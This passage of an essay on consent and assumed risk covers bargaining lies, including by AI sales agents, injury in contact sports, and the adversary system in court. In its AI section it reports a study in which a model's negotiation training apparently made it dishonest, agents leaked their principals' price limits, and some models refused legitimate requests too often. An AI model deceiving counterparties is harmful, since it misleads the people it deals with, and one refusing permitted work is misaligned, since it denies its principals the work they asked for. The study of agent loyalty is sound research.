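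Suppose the seller also says the roof is sound, when it needs $15,000 of repairs. With that roof, the house is worth only $77,000 to the buyer, and the seller won't go below $80,000, so no price suits them both. If she buys at $86,000, she loses $9,000 on a purchase she would have refused. The lie about the seller's lowest price could not have caused this loss, because she knew the most she would pay, whatever he said about the least he would accept.

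Strudler concludes that buyers don't assume the risk of lies about material aspects of a deal, because the harm falls disproportionately on them. A seller can lie about the condition of a roof, and the buyer can't. She could lie about whether she will be able to pay on time, though, and that may be just as unfair. The American model conduct rules for lawyers draw a similar line. Sherwood reports that they make an exception for estimates of price and for a party's intentions about settlement.

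The line is harder to draw in practice. Zach told Abe that other customers were interested, which was both a claim about the world and a way to hold out for a higher price. If the house seller invents a rival bidder, the buyer may decide that the house is worth more than she thought and raise her limit to $97,000. Her limit then no longer protects her, because the lie has raised it. A permission to lie about reservation prices should therefore not cover invented bidders, although haggling sellers often use them to hold out for a higher price.

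Even a bare lie about the lowest price the seller would accept may fail Strudler's conditions. The buyer needs somewhere to live, and if every seller bluffs, she can avoid the risk only by not buying a house. Strudler says that a naive buyer who doesn't foresee the bluff has not knowingly assumed the risk. The seller could also stay honest by asking for $90,000 and declining to discuss whether he would take less. Carson knows of no serious argument that withholding one's position is wrong. Refusing to answer might hint that the seller would take less, so it may protect him slightly less than a lie would. That seems a weak reason to call the lie necessary, at least when the buyer is inexperienced.

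### Bargaining with someone else's AI agent

Suppose the seller hands the whole sale to an AI agent, which bargains with the buyer by text message and tells her that the owner won't accept less than $90,000. She is a *counterparty*, a person who chooses to deal with an agent acting for someone else. The buyer chose to bargain, unlike the software maintainer, who never sought any dealings with the agent that took up her evenings. We can therefore apply Strudler's two conditions to the buyer's case.

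A buyer may not know that she is dealing with an AI agent. If she takes it for a human estate agent, she probably still expects some exaggeration about the price, so her mistake doesn't by itself show that she didn't assume that risk. Her mistake does matter for risks that she would run only with a machine, because she can't knowingly accept a risk that hasn't occurred to her. She might not guess, for example, that the agent is comparing her replies with those of forty other buyers as she types.

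A buyer who knows she is dealing with an AI may still not expect it to bluff. Many people have learned to distrust car salesmen, but they may read a company's chat assistant as they would a price list. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai 2025) mentions an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. A customer who trusted it was treating it as a source of information, which is what most such assistants are for. If a buyer would have discounted "nothing under $90,000" from a salesman but believes it from the assistant, she has not knowingly exposed herself to the bluff.

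She also can't easily find out how a particular agent will behave. Li and Shi (2026) report in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that, according to Anthropic, training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty." The company dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. So successive versions of a model may differ in how readily they deceive the person negotiating with them, and she will seldom know which version she is dealing with.

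Fairness also depends on whether the person being bluffed can use the same tactics. Strudler defends the car dealer's bluff partly because the dealer protects herself in a way that is "equally and fairly open to you." A person can bluff an AI agent, and evidence from Li and Shi suggests that bluffing sometimes helps.

Li and Shi's experiment, from June 2026, tested whether agents stay loyal to a principal when someone else pressures them. Each test gave a language model a private brief and had it talk to a counterparty that probed, flattered or invented deadlines. In their example, an agent selling a car for an owner who would accept $12,000 fails if it discloses that figure, gives in to an ultimatum or reveals that she is keen to sell. It also fails if it refuses the owner's legitimate requests, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. Li and Shi ran each of 13 models through 36 situations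 under each of three sets of instructions, and repeated the whole exercise five times.

| Models | Share of runs in which the agent failed its principal |
|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.5 to 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.3% |

The three worst models failed mainly because they refused legitimate requests, and they leaked a secret in only 3 per cent of conversations. The nine better models leaked in 12 per cent. On 24 new situations, which Li and Shi wrote after finishing all training, those models leaked in 18 per cent of conversations and gave away a private limit, such as a lowest price, in 9 per cent. A buyer who presses the seller's AI agent may therefore learn about the $80,000, which an experienced estate agent would be less likely to reveal.

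The experiment is weaker evidence of how agents treat the people they bargain with. Another language model played the counterparty, and Li and Shi acknowledge that people can use rapport and kinds of pressure that scripted opponents lack. The scores also count only failures towards the principal, so an agent that kept the owner's secrets by inventing a rival bidder would have counted as perfectly loyal. Bojie Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agent negotiates bills by telephone for its customers.

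Li and Shi wrote seven rules for the agents to follow. The rules describe the counterparty as a stranger whose claims nobody can verify, and they require the agent to keep its principal's limit private and to signal firmness without fabricating anything. So a principal can at least ask an agent to guard a reservation price honestly. The rules made no significant difference across the nine better models, and they made the three models that refused too much considerably worse. In the first of the five rounds, adding the rules raised the failure rate from 44 to 76 per cent for GPT-5-mini, from 63 to 71 per cent for GPT-5 and from 72 to 79 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. Still, an honest agent doesn't tire of saying that it won't discuss its limits or feel embarrassed when a buyer asks for the fifth time, which weakens the argument that its principal needs lies for protection.

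The bargaining is also less equal because the agent can haggle with every interested buyer at once, all night, at almost no cost to the seller, while each buyer gives up her evenings. A good human salesman outmatches a first-time buyer too, so such an advantage need not be unfair by itself. It is harder to defend when combined with deception that the buyer has no practical way to answer. If she sends her own agent, the contest is more even, though she may have little idea what it is claiming on her behalf.

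Whatever risk the buyer has assumed covers only some of the agent's tactics. Parmer (2024) makes this point about manipulation between people in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replying to Sophie Gibert. Gibert thinks a negotiator may flatter a man's ego but may not dredge up sensitive information to shame him into a bad bargain. Parmer grants, for the sake of argument, that people who join a negotiation lose their complaint against manipulation as such, but says the shamed man can still complain that the negotiator violated his privacy. An agent could search everything a buyer has ever posted and find out that she is getting divorced and must move by Friday. Expecting a bluff about the price gives her no reason to expect such a search, and she keeps her claim to be left alone.

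### Telling people whom they are dealing with

Disclosure can supply some of the knowledge that assumption of risk requires. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long encouraged human agents to say that they represent someone else, called the principal. Riedl and Desai explain that if an agent discloses the principal and has authority to make the contract, the contract binds the principal and the other party. If the agent keeps quiet, the other party can treat the agent as the buyer or seller and sue the agent for payment. Agents who claim more authority than they have can also owe damages for any loss this causes.

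These rules depend on the agent having something to lose. The seller's AI agent has no money and no career, so suing it would be useless. Riedl and Desai expect payment systems to identify the parties in most ordinary online purchases. They see a gap when an agent makes promises or haggles before anyone has to pay, because its principal could tell it to hide or lie about who he is, and could then back out. They propose that developers train agents to disclose their principals as part of training them to be honest.

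Legislation has concentrated on the narrower question of whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

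A message that begins "I am an AI assistant" would correct the buyer who thought she was writing to an estate agent, but it wouldn't tell her that the assistant may misstate the lowest price. The seller could add a notice saying so, and she would then bargain knowingly. Sherwood's objection suggests that few sellers would want to, because a warned buyer would give less weight to the $90,000 and ask for a better number. A seller who leaves the notice out because the bluff works better on people who don't expect it can hardly claim that those people assumed the risk.

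## Consent to injury in contact sports

A rugby player knows fairly exactly what her opponents may do to her and still plays, whereas a house buyer has to guess which tactics the seller will use. Of all the people who are told they agreed to be hurt, athletes are the least able to deny it, which is probably why people who defend other practices so often compare those practices to games.

Suppose a rugby player breaks her wrist in a legal tackle. The laws of rugby let opponents tackle her when she has the ball but forbid tackles above the shoulders, so she and the tackler both knew what she was permitting. She could have taken up tennis instead, or walked off at half-time, without losing much. A referee, not the tackler, decides whether a tackle was legal, and he can stop play when someone is hurt. Her permission covers only play during the match, so if the same opponent knocked her down in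 the car park an hour later, it would be an assault.

A player may also do to her opponents whatever they may do to her. Consent doesn't strictly require this, since surgical patients agree to be cut without gaining any right to cut others. But players who both give and take blows have a reason to keep the rules tolerable, and neither side can easily complain that the other wrote them to suit itself. The same is true of professionals, except that they can't leave the sport as easily because they would lose their living.

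### The rule and its exception

In English criminal law, as Lord Woolf restated in *Regina v Barnes* (2004), consent is always a defence if nobody suffers bodily harm, but, "exceptional situations apart", nobody can consent to someone inflicting bodily harm on them. Bodily harm includes any hurt that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is more than trifling, so many injuries in an ordinary game of rugby qualify.

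In *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of a group of men who had beaten and wounded consenting partners in sado-masochistic encounters. Lord Templeman, in the majority, listed activities that remain lawful even though they injure people, such as surgery, tattooing, ear-piercing and "violent sports including boxing".

The exception grew out of cases about fighting. In *R v Coney* (1882) the judges held that a public prize-fight was unlawful whatever the fighters had agreed. Stephen J thought consent was a good defence in wrestling, football or sparring with gloves, which seldom endanger life. Hawkins J said that a man may give up his own right to sue but cannot stop the Crown from prosecuting. On this view, the state could punish a beating for the public's sake even if the beaten fighter had no complaint against his opponent. So the criminal law is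 an imperfect guide to whether one person's consent released another from a duty.

Barnes was an amateur footballer whose late sliding tackle seriously injured an opponent's leg. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, he accepted that the tackle was hard but said it was fair and the injury was an accident. A jury convicted him, but the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction. Lord Woolf noted that most organised sports have their own disciplinary procedures and that an injured player can sue. He reserved prosecution for conduct "sufficiently grave to be properly categorised as criminal". Whether conduct is that grave depends on the type of sport, the level of play, the nature of the act, the degree of force, the risk of injury and the defendant's state of mind.

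Whether the victim consented to a tackle can depend on the defendant's intention. Footballers permit attempts to win the ball but not attempts to break a leg, so the same kick to the shin can fall inside or outside their consent.

Canadian courts reached a similar position in ice hockey cases. After two professionals, Maki and Green, swung their sticks at each other in a 1969 exhibition game, the courts acquitted both and remarked that players who enter the arena consent to a great many assaults. In *R v Cey* (1989), a player had cross-checked an opponent from behind into the boards. Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal considered much the same factors as the English court did fifteen years later, and held that some acts are too dangerous to fall within a player's consent. *R v Jobidon* (1991) concerned a man who agreed to a fist fight outside a bar and was killed in it. The Supreme Court of Canada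 held that adults cannot validly consent to a fist fight in which they mean to cause more than trivial injury. It exempted rough sports, as long as the force stays within the customary norms and rules of the game, because it thought sport has social value.

Under section 2.11 of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures, consent excuses injuries that aren't serious. It also excuses serious injuries if they are reasonably foreseeable hazards of taking part together in a lawful sport or other lawful joint activity. That test is based on what a player should expect, which Applbaum insisted is not the same as what she permits.

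Claims for damages are decided on different grounds. Kendra Knight joined a game of touch football at a Super Bowl party and, by her account, asked Michael Jewett to play less roughly. On the next play he ran into her and stepped on her hand, and she eventually lost a finger. In *Knight v Jewett* (1992) the Supreme Court of California rejected her claim. The lead opinion held that a player is liable only if he injures someone intentionally or behaves so recklessly that his conduct is entirely outside the ordinary range of the sport. It based this on the duties players owe each other rather than on Knight's consent. Players have no duty to each other to avoid ordinary carelessness, it held, partly because fear of lawsuits would make people play timidly. If that is right, Jewett had no such duty for Knight to waive by consenting. English courts can be lenient too. *Consent and the Rules of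 the Game* (Fafinski, 2005) describes a case in which a rider galloped round a corner too fast and injured a photographer, which the court called an error of judgment rather than negligence.

### Why a foul can fall within consent

The barrister Edward Grayson argued that the criminal law should deal with all foul play that causes injury. His reasoning was roughly that players cannot have agreed to a tackle that breaks the rules, such as a late one. Pendlebury reports in *The Regulation of on-the-ball Offences* that few academics agreed with him.

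Lawyers distinguish the written rules of a sport from its *playing culture*, the way people in the sport actually play and expect others to play, including common fouls. A judge in 1878 spoke of the "rules and practices" of football, and Lord Woolf accepted the idea much more openly. He said that people can expect some conduct outside the rules in the heat of the moment, and that even a foul that deserves a sending-off may not be criminal.

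Some fouls fall within consent because nobody can try to win a ball at speed without sometimes arriving late, not merely because players expect fouls. Someone who permits hard tackling permits honest attempts at it, including the ones that go wrong. Under the written rules, these fouls are also part of the game, since they are penalised with a free kick or a card and play then restarts. Assumption of risk may describe the resulting injury better than consent does. Lord Mustill relied on both ideas in a passage from *Brown* that Pendlebury quotes. A rugby player agrees to the tackle and assumes the risk that it will do serious damage, but he doesn't agree that anyone may do that damage deliberately.

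A player who punches an opponent while the ball is at the other end of the pitch isn't trying to do anything the rules allow. In *R v Billinghurst* (1978), a rugby player punched an opponent off the ball and broke his jaw. He argued that punching was common in the game, but the jury convicted him. *Good Clean Sport*, an essay on American and Canadian cases, describes similar convictions of a young American football player who punched an opponent after a tackle and a basketball player who broke an opponent's jaw.

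Professional ice hockey makes the distinction hard to apply, because since 1922 the National Hockey League has punished fighting with five minutes off the ice instead of expulsion. Teams hired "enforcers" to fight. One of them, Jody Shelley, scored 18 goals in 627 games and spent 1,538 minutes in penalties. Two enforcers who drop their gloves and square up have agreed to fight about as plainly as two boxers. In 2000 a Canadian court convicted another enforcer, Marty McSorley, of assault for hitting Donald Brashear on the head with his stick. Any willingness Brashear had to fight that night would not have included consent to being hit with a stick.

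When the violence happens close to the ball, results are harder to predict. These are some of the cases Pendlebury discusses.

| Player | What he did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blissett, professional football, 1992 | Elbow in a jump for the ball; broke an opponent's cheekbone and eye socket | Acquittal |
| Goodwin, amateur rugby league, 1995 | Elbow to the head of a man who had just chipped the ball over him | Four months in prison, after appeal |
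| Thatcher, professional football, 2006 | Elbow to the face; knocked an opponent unconscious | Eight-match ban and £30,000 fine; no prosecution |
| Chapman, amateur football, 2010 | Stamp with studs showing; badly broke an opponent's leg | Guilty plea; six months in prison |
| Evans, rugby union, 2010 | Stamp on the head; slight bruising | Acquittal on the judge's order |
| Jennings, rugby union, 2010 | Struck an opponent's eye with the heel of his hand and blinded it | Five-year ban; no prosecution |

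Consent can't explain this pattern. Neither Mendes, whom Thatcher knocked out with an elbow to the face, nor Chapman's opponent, who was stamped on, had agreed to be hurt that way. Pendlebury suggests that prosecutors hold back when a sport's own tribunal is strict, though Chapman had already served an 84-day ban. He also argues that the law should draw the line in the same place for amateurs and professionals.

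The Blissett trial also shows that playing culture is awkward evidence. Graham Kelly, then chief executive of the Football Association, testified that a regular spectator would expect to see at least fifty such challenges in a game. That frequency would mean players knew about the elbows, but it might equally mean that referees were tolerating something many players hated and could not stop.

### When injury is the aim

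Injury is a by-product of rugby, but a boxer tries to hurt his opponent, and a reliable way to win is to hit him on the head until he can't get up. Mustill's description of contact sports therefore doesn't fit boxing, which he treated as a special case that the law leaves alone because society tolerates it. Templeman was no more approving, remarking that "rightly or wrongly" the courts had accepted boxing.

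Boxers' consent is in one respect clearer than footballers'. Each boxer has agreed to be punched, so nobody has to consult the playing culture to establish that. But there is doubt about whether a person can permit something this dangerous. A mountaineer may run a greater risk of death, but his sport doesn't require anyone else to harm him. It is unclear whether that difference should affect the boxer's own complaint, since he asked for an opponent who would try to hit him.

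John Cooney, a 28-year-old boxer, died in February 2025, a week after suffering a head injury in a fight at the Ulster Hall in Belfast. The Irish Times' *Search for hydration expert under way to assist Belfast inquest* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the inquest still had no such expert. Boxers commonly sweat off weight before a weigh-in. The cause of Cooney's death is for the inquest to decide, but in general a boxer who doesn't know that his preparation has made punches more dangerous has not consented to the added danger.

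Boxing also depends on its referee more than rugby does. A concussed fighter relies on the referee or his own corner to stop the fight, and if they are slow, he cannot get out when he most needs to.

### Brain injury that appears years later

Chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) is a progressive brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head. Boxing247's *Ricky Hatton Inquest Confirms Cause Of Death, Intent Unclear* reports that a post-mortem found evidence of it in Hatton, a former world champion who died in 2025 at 46. The disease was not the medical cause of his death, and a pathologist quoted in Entertainment Daily's *Ricky Hatton inquest* said his case was at the milder end of the range. His family had noticed his short-term memory declining.

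Every boxer can picture a broken nose, which heals in a few weeks. But brain damage can build up over hundreds of blows from opponents and sparring partners, and the boxer may feel nothing for years. A boxer can therefore consent to each punch without ever having considered the cumulative damage.

How far the missing information undermines a player's consent depends on who else lacked it. If a footballer and the man who tackled him were equally ignorant, it is hard to say that the tackler wronged him, just as a surgeon doesn't wrong a patient by failing to mention a side effect that nobody has discovered. The same isn't true of a league that knew about the danger and kept quiet. Retired American footballers sued the National Football League, claiming it had done this, and the league settled without admitting it. If such a claim is true, the players' consent may still be a defence for their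 opponents, but not for the league.

Boxers have had some warning since 1928, when the pathologist Harrison Martland described "punch drunk" fighters. But a 19-year-old can learn little about his own chances from a general warning that boxing damages the brain, and the warning doesn't help an older fighter who can't tell how much damage he already has. Consent covers this risk only if somebody keeps telling athletes what researchers find and giving them a real chance to stop.

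### The death of Adam Johnson

On 28 October 2023 Adam Johnson, an American playing ice hockey for the Nottingham Panthers, skated with the puck into the Sheffield Steelers' defensive zone. Matt Petgrave of Sheffield collided with another Nottingham player nearby. According to The Nightly's *Man arrested after death of Adam Johnson will not face charges*, Petgrave's left skate rose as he began to fall, and the blade struck Johnson in the neck. Johnson died soon afterwards.

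Police arrested a man on suspicion of manslaughter two weeks after the ice hockey player Adam Johnson died. Prosecutors decided on 29 April 2025 not to charge the man, according to rdnewsNOW's *Man arrested following death of ice hockey player Adam Johnson* (2025). In the Crown Prosecution Service's *No charges for ice hockey player following the death of Adam Johnson*, the prosecutor Michael Quinn said there was "not a realistic prospect of conviction for any criminal offence". The statement gives no further reasons, so it is unclear whether consent played any part.

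No rule of hockey permits a skate to the neck, and no player agrees to one. Johnson plausibly accepted the risk that somebody might fall badly in a fast game played on blades. His acceptance of that risk would answer a complaint about an accident, but not one about a deliberate kick.

Accepting danger from other players doesn't mean accepting whatever precautions the organisers take. The league has required neck guards since 1 January 2024, after Johnson's death. *Medics called to Nottingham Panthers star's injury found 'chaotic scene'* (Higgens, 2026) reports that at a hearing in April 2026 the coroner, Tanyka Rawden, cited a paramedic's evidence of having to climb over the barriers because nobody could show the crew onto the ice. She decided that a jury would hear the inquest, which will examine the cause of the injury and the medical care, and said it was unlikely to take place in 2026.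 An inquest can't find anyone guilty or liable, but it may show how easily somebody could have reduced the risk, which bears on whether it was fair to leave that risk with the players.

### Choice, social value and accepted pastimes

One defence of the sporting exception is that adults may decide what happens to their own bodies. Lord Mustill took roughly this approach in his dissent in *R v Brown* (1993), arguing that the state should interfere with how people live only as much as it must to balance their interests against everyone else's. This argument supports the men in *Brown* as well as it supports boxers, so it can't explain why the law makes an exception only for the boxers.

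Social value can explain why the law makes an exception for contact sports. In 1981 the English Court of Appeal said that people should not injure each other "for no good reason" and counted properly conducted games among the good reasons. Sport keeps people fit and brings them together. On this account, the public benefit justifies the exception, and the player's consent is only a condition for it.

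*Good Clean Sport* goes further and calls implied consent a legal fiction, which courts use to protect violence they find honourable. Its main evidence is two New York cases. In 1976 a court convicted a young footballer who had punched an opponent, and in 1998 another court dismissed a charge against a young hockey player who had struck an opponent on the neck with his stick after the whistle, in a no-contact league. The essay explains the different outcomes by saying that the punch was a loss of temper and the blow with the stick was a way of policing the game. It is at least as likely that two trial courts, 22 years apart, disagreed. *A Different Ball Game* makes the more modest claim that liability in sport depends on the nature of the defendant's act.

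The objection that the law merely favours accepted pastimes is harder to dismiss. Cooper and James (2012), in *Entertainment-The painful process of rethinking consent*, discuss people who agree to injury for television. Templeman did give reasons against the men in *Brown* that concerned whether their partners knew the risks and were free to leave. He said that the men used drink and drugs to obtain consent, that their partners were usually manacled and that nobody could predict how bad the injuries would be. But the partners had a code word for stopping, and he acknowledged that none of them was permanently injured, whereas many boxers are. It is doubtful that boxing would have met the same standards.

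This objection weakens the legal exception more than the moral argument from consent. A boxer who knew the rules and entered freely has no grounds for complaint about a punch the rules allow, whether or not boxing does society any good.

Someone who defends harm in another practice by comparing it to sport has to show that the person harmed chose to enter, could have stayed out or left without great loss, and knew which acts to expect, not merely that things might get rough. Showing that the practice is useful isn't enough. An act the written rules don't cover has to be a hazard of doing what they allow. Someone other than the person who did the harm should be able to judge it and stop it, and the harm should fall only on participants. An election meets some of these conditions, since candidates choose to stand and are exposed to much the same attacks. But no referee stops a strategist who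 lies, and the lie also deceives voters, who aren't competing. A conscript never chose to enter a war, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the comparison of war with a boxing match.

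## Whether litigants consent to the adversary system

In most lawsuits one side did not want to take part, although a court has some of the features that make consent believable in sport. It has written rules, a judge who can stop the proceedings, and two sides who are allowed to do much the same things to each other.

In an *adversary system*, each side argues its own version of the facts and the law before a neutral arbiter. Freedman describes this arbiter as "relatively passive" in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*. Because the judge largely waits for the lawyers to raise points, the lawyers' tactics can decide a case, and those tactics can also hurt people.

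### What lawyers may do within the rules

Much of the harm happens before trial. A lawyer can file motions that are expensive to answer, ask for postponements, and make the other side hand over private letters and bank statements. At trial he can make an honest person look like a liar. He can also defeat a claim he knows to be just if the plaintiff filed it a week after the legal deadline.

Wright, in *Cross-Examining Legal Ethics*, discusses two kinds of questioning that would be hard to defend outside a courtroom. In one, a defence lawyer humiliates a rape complainant, knowing that his questions are unlikely to help the jury. In the other, an innocent client tells his lawyer in confidence that a damaging witness is telling the truth, and the lawyer tries to discredit her anyway because the rest of the evidence looks bad. Wright quotes Judge Jerome Frank's observation that a lawyer with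 no doubts about such a witness still "considers it his duty to create a false impression" of her if he can.

A lawyer's silence can also do harm. Spaulding (2008), in *The Rule of Law in Action*, retells a story from Samuel Williston's autobiography. Williston had defended a client in a financial dispute and won. In explaining his decision, the chief justice relied on a supposed fact, but Williston had a letter in front of him showing it was wrong. The other side's lawyer had never asked about the letter. Williston kept quiet, and wrote that he had no doubt this was proper, though it made him somewhat uncomfortable.

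Under American conduct rules, lawyers should use legal procedures only for legitimate purposes and not to harass people. Colorado Lawyer's *The Cost of Unexamined Zeal* treats such duties as limits on zeal for a client. Wright worries that this wording still permits harassment that helps the client. But the rules rarely require ruthlessness. According to Verdict's *What It Means to Be a Zealous Advocate* (2024), only Massachusetts and the District of Columbia expressly require zealous advocacy. So a lawyer who says the rules made him humiliate a witness is usually wrong, though the rules may have allowed it.

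### How people come to court, and what refusing would cost

| Person | How they became involved | What refusing would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Chose to sue | The claim |
| Civil defendant | Somebody sued them | Usually a default judgment, an automatic win for the plaintiff |
| Accused | The state charged them | The case goes ahead anyway, unless they plead guilty and take the punishment |
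| Subpoenaed witness | A court ordered them to testify | A fine or jail for contempt of court |
| Child or creditor affected by the judgment | Other people's lawsuit | They may have no chance to refuse |

The accused and the witness did not choose to take part in the case, much like Hume's sleeping man, who wakes aboard a ship. The witness is arguably worse off than the accused, because she usually has no lawyer and nothing to gain. A child whose parents are fighting over custody did not join the lawsuit, and neither did a creditor who finds that a court has given the debtor's house to somebody else.

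The civil defendant is a harder case because she can refuse by ignoring the summons. In American debt cases, most defendants ignore it or never see it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) contrasts today's courts with those of 1990, when a typical civil case had a lawyer on each side. Many of the plaintiffs are now debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid debts cheaply and try to collect the full amount.

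In studies collected by Pew Charitable Trusts (2020), default judgments ended 71 per cent of debt buyers' lawsuits filed in five Colorado counties from 2013 to 2015, about 80 per cent of those in New York City from 2006 to 2008, and more than 80 per cent of those in Washington State's superior court from 2012 to 2016. These figures are old and come from particular courts, but newer evidence is similar. Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) reports that up to 82 per cent of debt lawsuits end in default. *One-Sided Litigation*, a study of 2.2 million cases in California, found that consumers took part in fewer than 10 per cent. Filings rose again in 2025, when St. Louis County in Missouri had almost twice as many as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

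Silence counted as tacit consent for Simmons's board members because they knew what was going on and could easily have objected. Many debtors don't know they are being sued. In many places a plaintiff need only post the papers to the defendant's last known address, and some process servers have falsely sworn that they delivered the papers. Debtors who do know may find it hard to object. In many states they must file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, and sometimes pay hundreds of dollars in fees, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Debt collection lawsuits*.

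Pew Charitable Trusts acknowledges that little evidence exists on why people don't respond to debt suits. Some probably owe the money and see no point in missing work to say so. They have arguably conceded the debt, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to anything the creditor's lawyer might have done to them in court.

A defendant who defaults may also not owe the debt, because the court usually makes no finding about whether it is valid or whether the plaintiff has sued the right person. The Journalist's Resource describes a sample of 88 debt buyers' lawsuits in Connecticut, none of which met all the state's document requirements, yet the debt buyer won most of them by default. The judgment can then grow for years. In 2014 a collector in Washington State won a judgment for a medical debt of $9,861. By 2019 the woman who owed it had paid roughly $8,500 but still owed another $8,500 because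 of interest and other costs.

A defendant who appears in court to avoid these consequences hasn't consented either. The woman whose former business partner sued her is there because she would otherwise lose. Her partner created her predicament, whereas a surgeon who treats a burst appendix didn't cause it, and the partner's lawyer would be the one claiming that she agreed to be there.

### The case for consent

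Applbaum concludes that arguments from consent and tacit consent either fail to justify sharp tactics or require conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice. But some arguments are better than the bare claim that everyone in court has agreed to be there.

The most obvious argument that litigants consent is that the plaintiff chose to sue, and chose where and when. This is a good argument against companies that sue for a living. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23 per cent of all debt cases in 2025 in the four states with available data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. A firm that knows how the courts work and buys debts it may sue on can hardly complain when a defendant's lawyer makes it prove them. The argument is weaker against a person with one just claim. The state forbids her to take her money back by force, so the courts may be her only way to get a remedy that her opponent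 won't give her willingly. Freedman himself says that people with grievances come to lawyers "as an alternative to fighting it out physically."

Arbitration clauses look like even clearer evidence of consent, since the parties agree in advance how they will settle a dispute. Two companies that negotiate such a clause have chosen their procedure, but it is a way of staying out of court. Terms that consumers accept without reading are much weaker evidence of consent. The lack of a clause doesn't show that people have accepted the courts, because they may have had no chance to negotiate one, as when a driver hits a pedestrian.

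Defenders can also say that litigants are free to settle, as a boxer is free to quit. But settling, unlike quitting a fight, requires the other side's agreement. A defendant who owes nothing has to pay to get it, and the amount depends on how bad the alternative is. Freedman observes that people in power don't ordinarily negotiate unless they face a credible threat of a successful lawsuit. Sharp tactics by a defendant lower the settlement, since a plaintiff who expects two more years of motions will take less. Some people also settle without understanding the terms. Pew mentions a widower, struggling with medical bills after his wife's death, who unwittingly agreed to give a hospital $23,000 from the eventual sale of his house.

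The remaining argument is that a litigant who hires a partisan lawyer can't object when the other side does the same. This fits Williston's opponent, who would presumably have wanted his own lawyer to keep quiet about a damaging letter. But it shows only that his objection would be inconsistent, not that he consented. A man who hits back when attacked has not agreed to a fight, and a woman who hires a lawyer after being sued is defending herself in much the same way. She can also consistently object to tactics she would not let her own lawyer use.

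Most of the debt defendants have no lawyer, so the argument from consistency does not apply to them. Among those who had official notice of the suit, 10 per cent had a lawyer in a sample of 446 Texas cases, and none did in a sample of 365 from New York City. Pew's 2026 figure is below 4 per cent. In a study of more than 165,000 Utah cases, defendants with lawyers won 53 per cent of the time and those without won 19 per cent. Some of that gap may exist because people with good defences are more likely to hire a lawyer, but it is large enough to suggest that the two sides do not compete on equal terms.

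### Whether the lawyer needs the opponent's consent

The best-known defenders of zealous lawyers do not appeal to the opponent's consent. Charles Fried, in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), compared the lawyer to a "special purpose friend". *Kennedy Tribute for Fried* (Kennedy 2025) quotes Fried's remark that "justice is not all", and that we may reserve some of our concern and give it where we like. If he is right, a lawyer may favour her client for the same reason that anyone may favour a friend, and she does not need the opponent's consent.

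Friendship explains favouring a person better than it explains harming others on their behalf. You may spend every evening helping a friend with his divorce, but you may not lie to his wife for him. Fried accepted a limit of this kind. He thought a lawyer should not personally abuse a witness but may exploit the legal rules for her client, even if the result is unjust. On his view the system is then responsible for the injustice, but that does not help the person who suffers it.

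Freedman relies on rights, treating the adversary system as a set of constitutional protections for individual dignity, including the right to a lawyer and the right to confront witnesses. To show what happens without them, he describes a Bulgarian treason trial in which the defence lawyer said he must help the prosecution find the truth, and ridiculed his own client's defence. The court had the client executed, and the verdict later turned out to be wrong. Freedman also argued that a lawyer shouldn't spare a truthful witness merely because the client was candid with the lawyer, since that would penalise the client for his honesty.

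This argument is strong when the state is trying to imprison the client. For civil cases, Freedman points to what determined lawyers have won for minorities, tenants and consumers. But the opponent in a civil case is usually another private party, and often a person with as much dignity as the client. Respect for dignity can't by itself justify degrading that person.

In *The adversary system excuse*, first published in 1983, the philosopher David Luban (2009) rejects the argument from consent outright. Spaulding reports his view that Americans never consented to the system, formally or otherwise, and that their absorbing it into their shared practices shows it is acceptable but not that it is morally better than the alternatives. According to Gillers (1986), in *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person?*, Luban thinks the only defence that survives in civil cases is the pragmatic one that we need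 some system, this one seems to do as good a job as any, and replacing it would not be worthwhile. Such a weak defence, he says, "can excuse only the slightest moral wrongs."

Ellmann (1990), in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy*, sets out the test that Luban applies. A role excuses an act only if the institution is justified, the institution needs the role, the role requires a certain kind of behaviour, and the act is of that kind. Luban lets most criminal defence lawyers fight without restraint because they protect individuals from the state. He extends this to civil cases with a similar imbalance of power, such as a refrigerator buyer's dispute with a large finance company. Yet he would restrain the lawyer for a man accused of rape, even if the man faces twenty years in prison, because he counts the woman among the powerless. Ellmann finds these principles ambiguous and in some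 respects unfair.

Spaulding raises a different objection. If the excuse excludes even modest wrongs, lawyers will betray their clients so often that clients will stop trusting them, but if it excludes only grave wrongs, Luban has not changed much. Lawyers also seldom know enough to be sure which side deserves to win.

Dare (2004), in *Mere-Zeal, Hyper-Zeal and the Ethical Obligations of Lawyers*, takes a middle position. *Mere-zeal* is the determined pursuit of what the law entitles a client to, while *hyper-zeal* is the pursuit of any advantage the law can be made to yield. Dare thinks the lawyer's role calls only for mere-zeal. People who disagree about morality can still live together under common laws, and on his account lawyers make sure that everybody gets what those laws grant. This division of labour doesn't need the opponent's agreement, because she has no say over her neighbour's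 legal rights. Gillers gives the sceptic's reply to such arguments, that lawyers ordinarily turn away people who can't pay.

### A tenant beaten by delay

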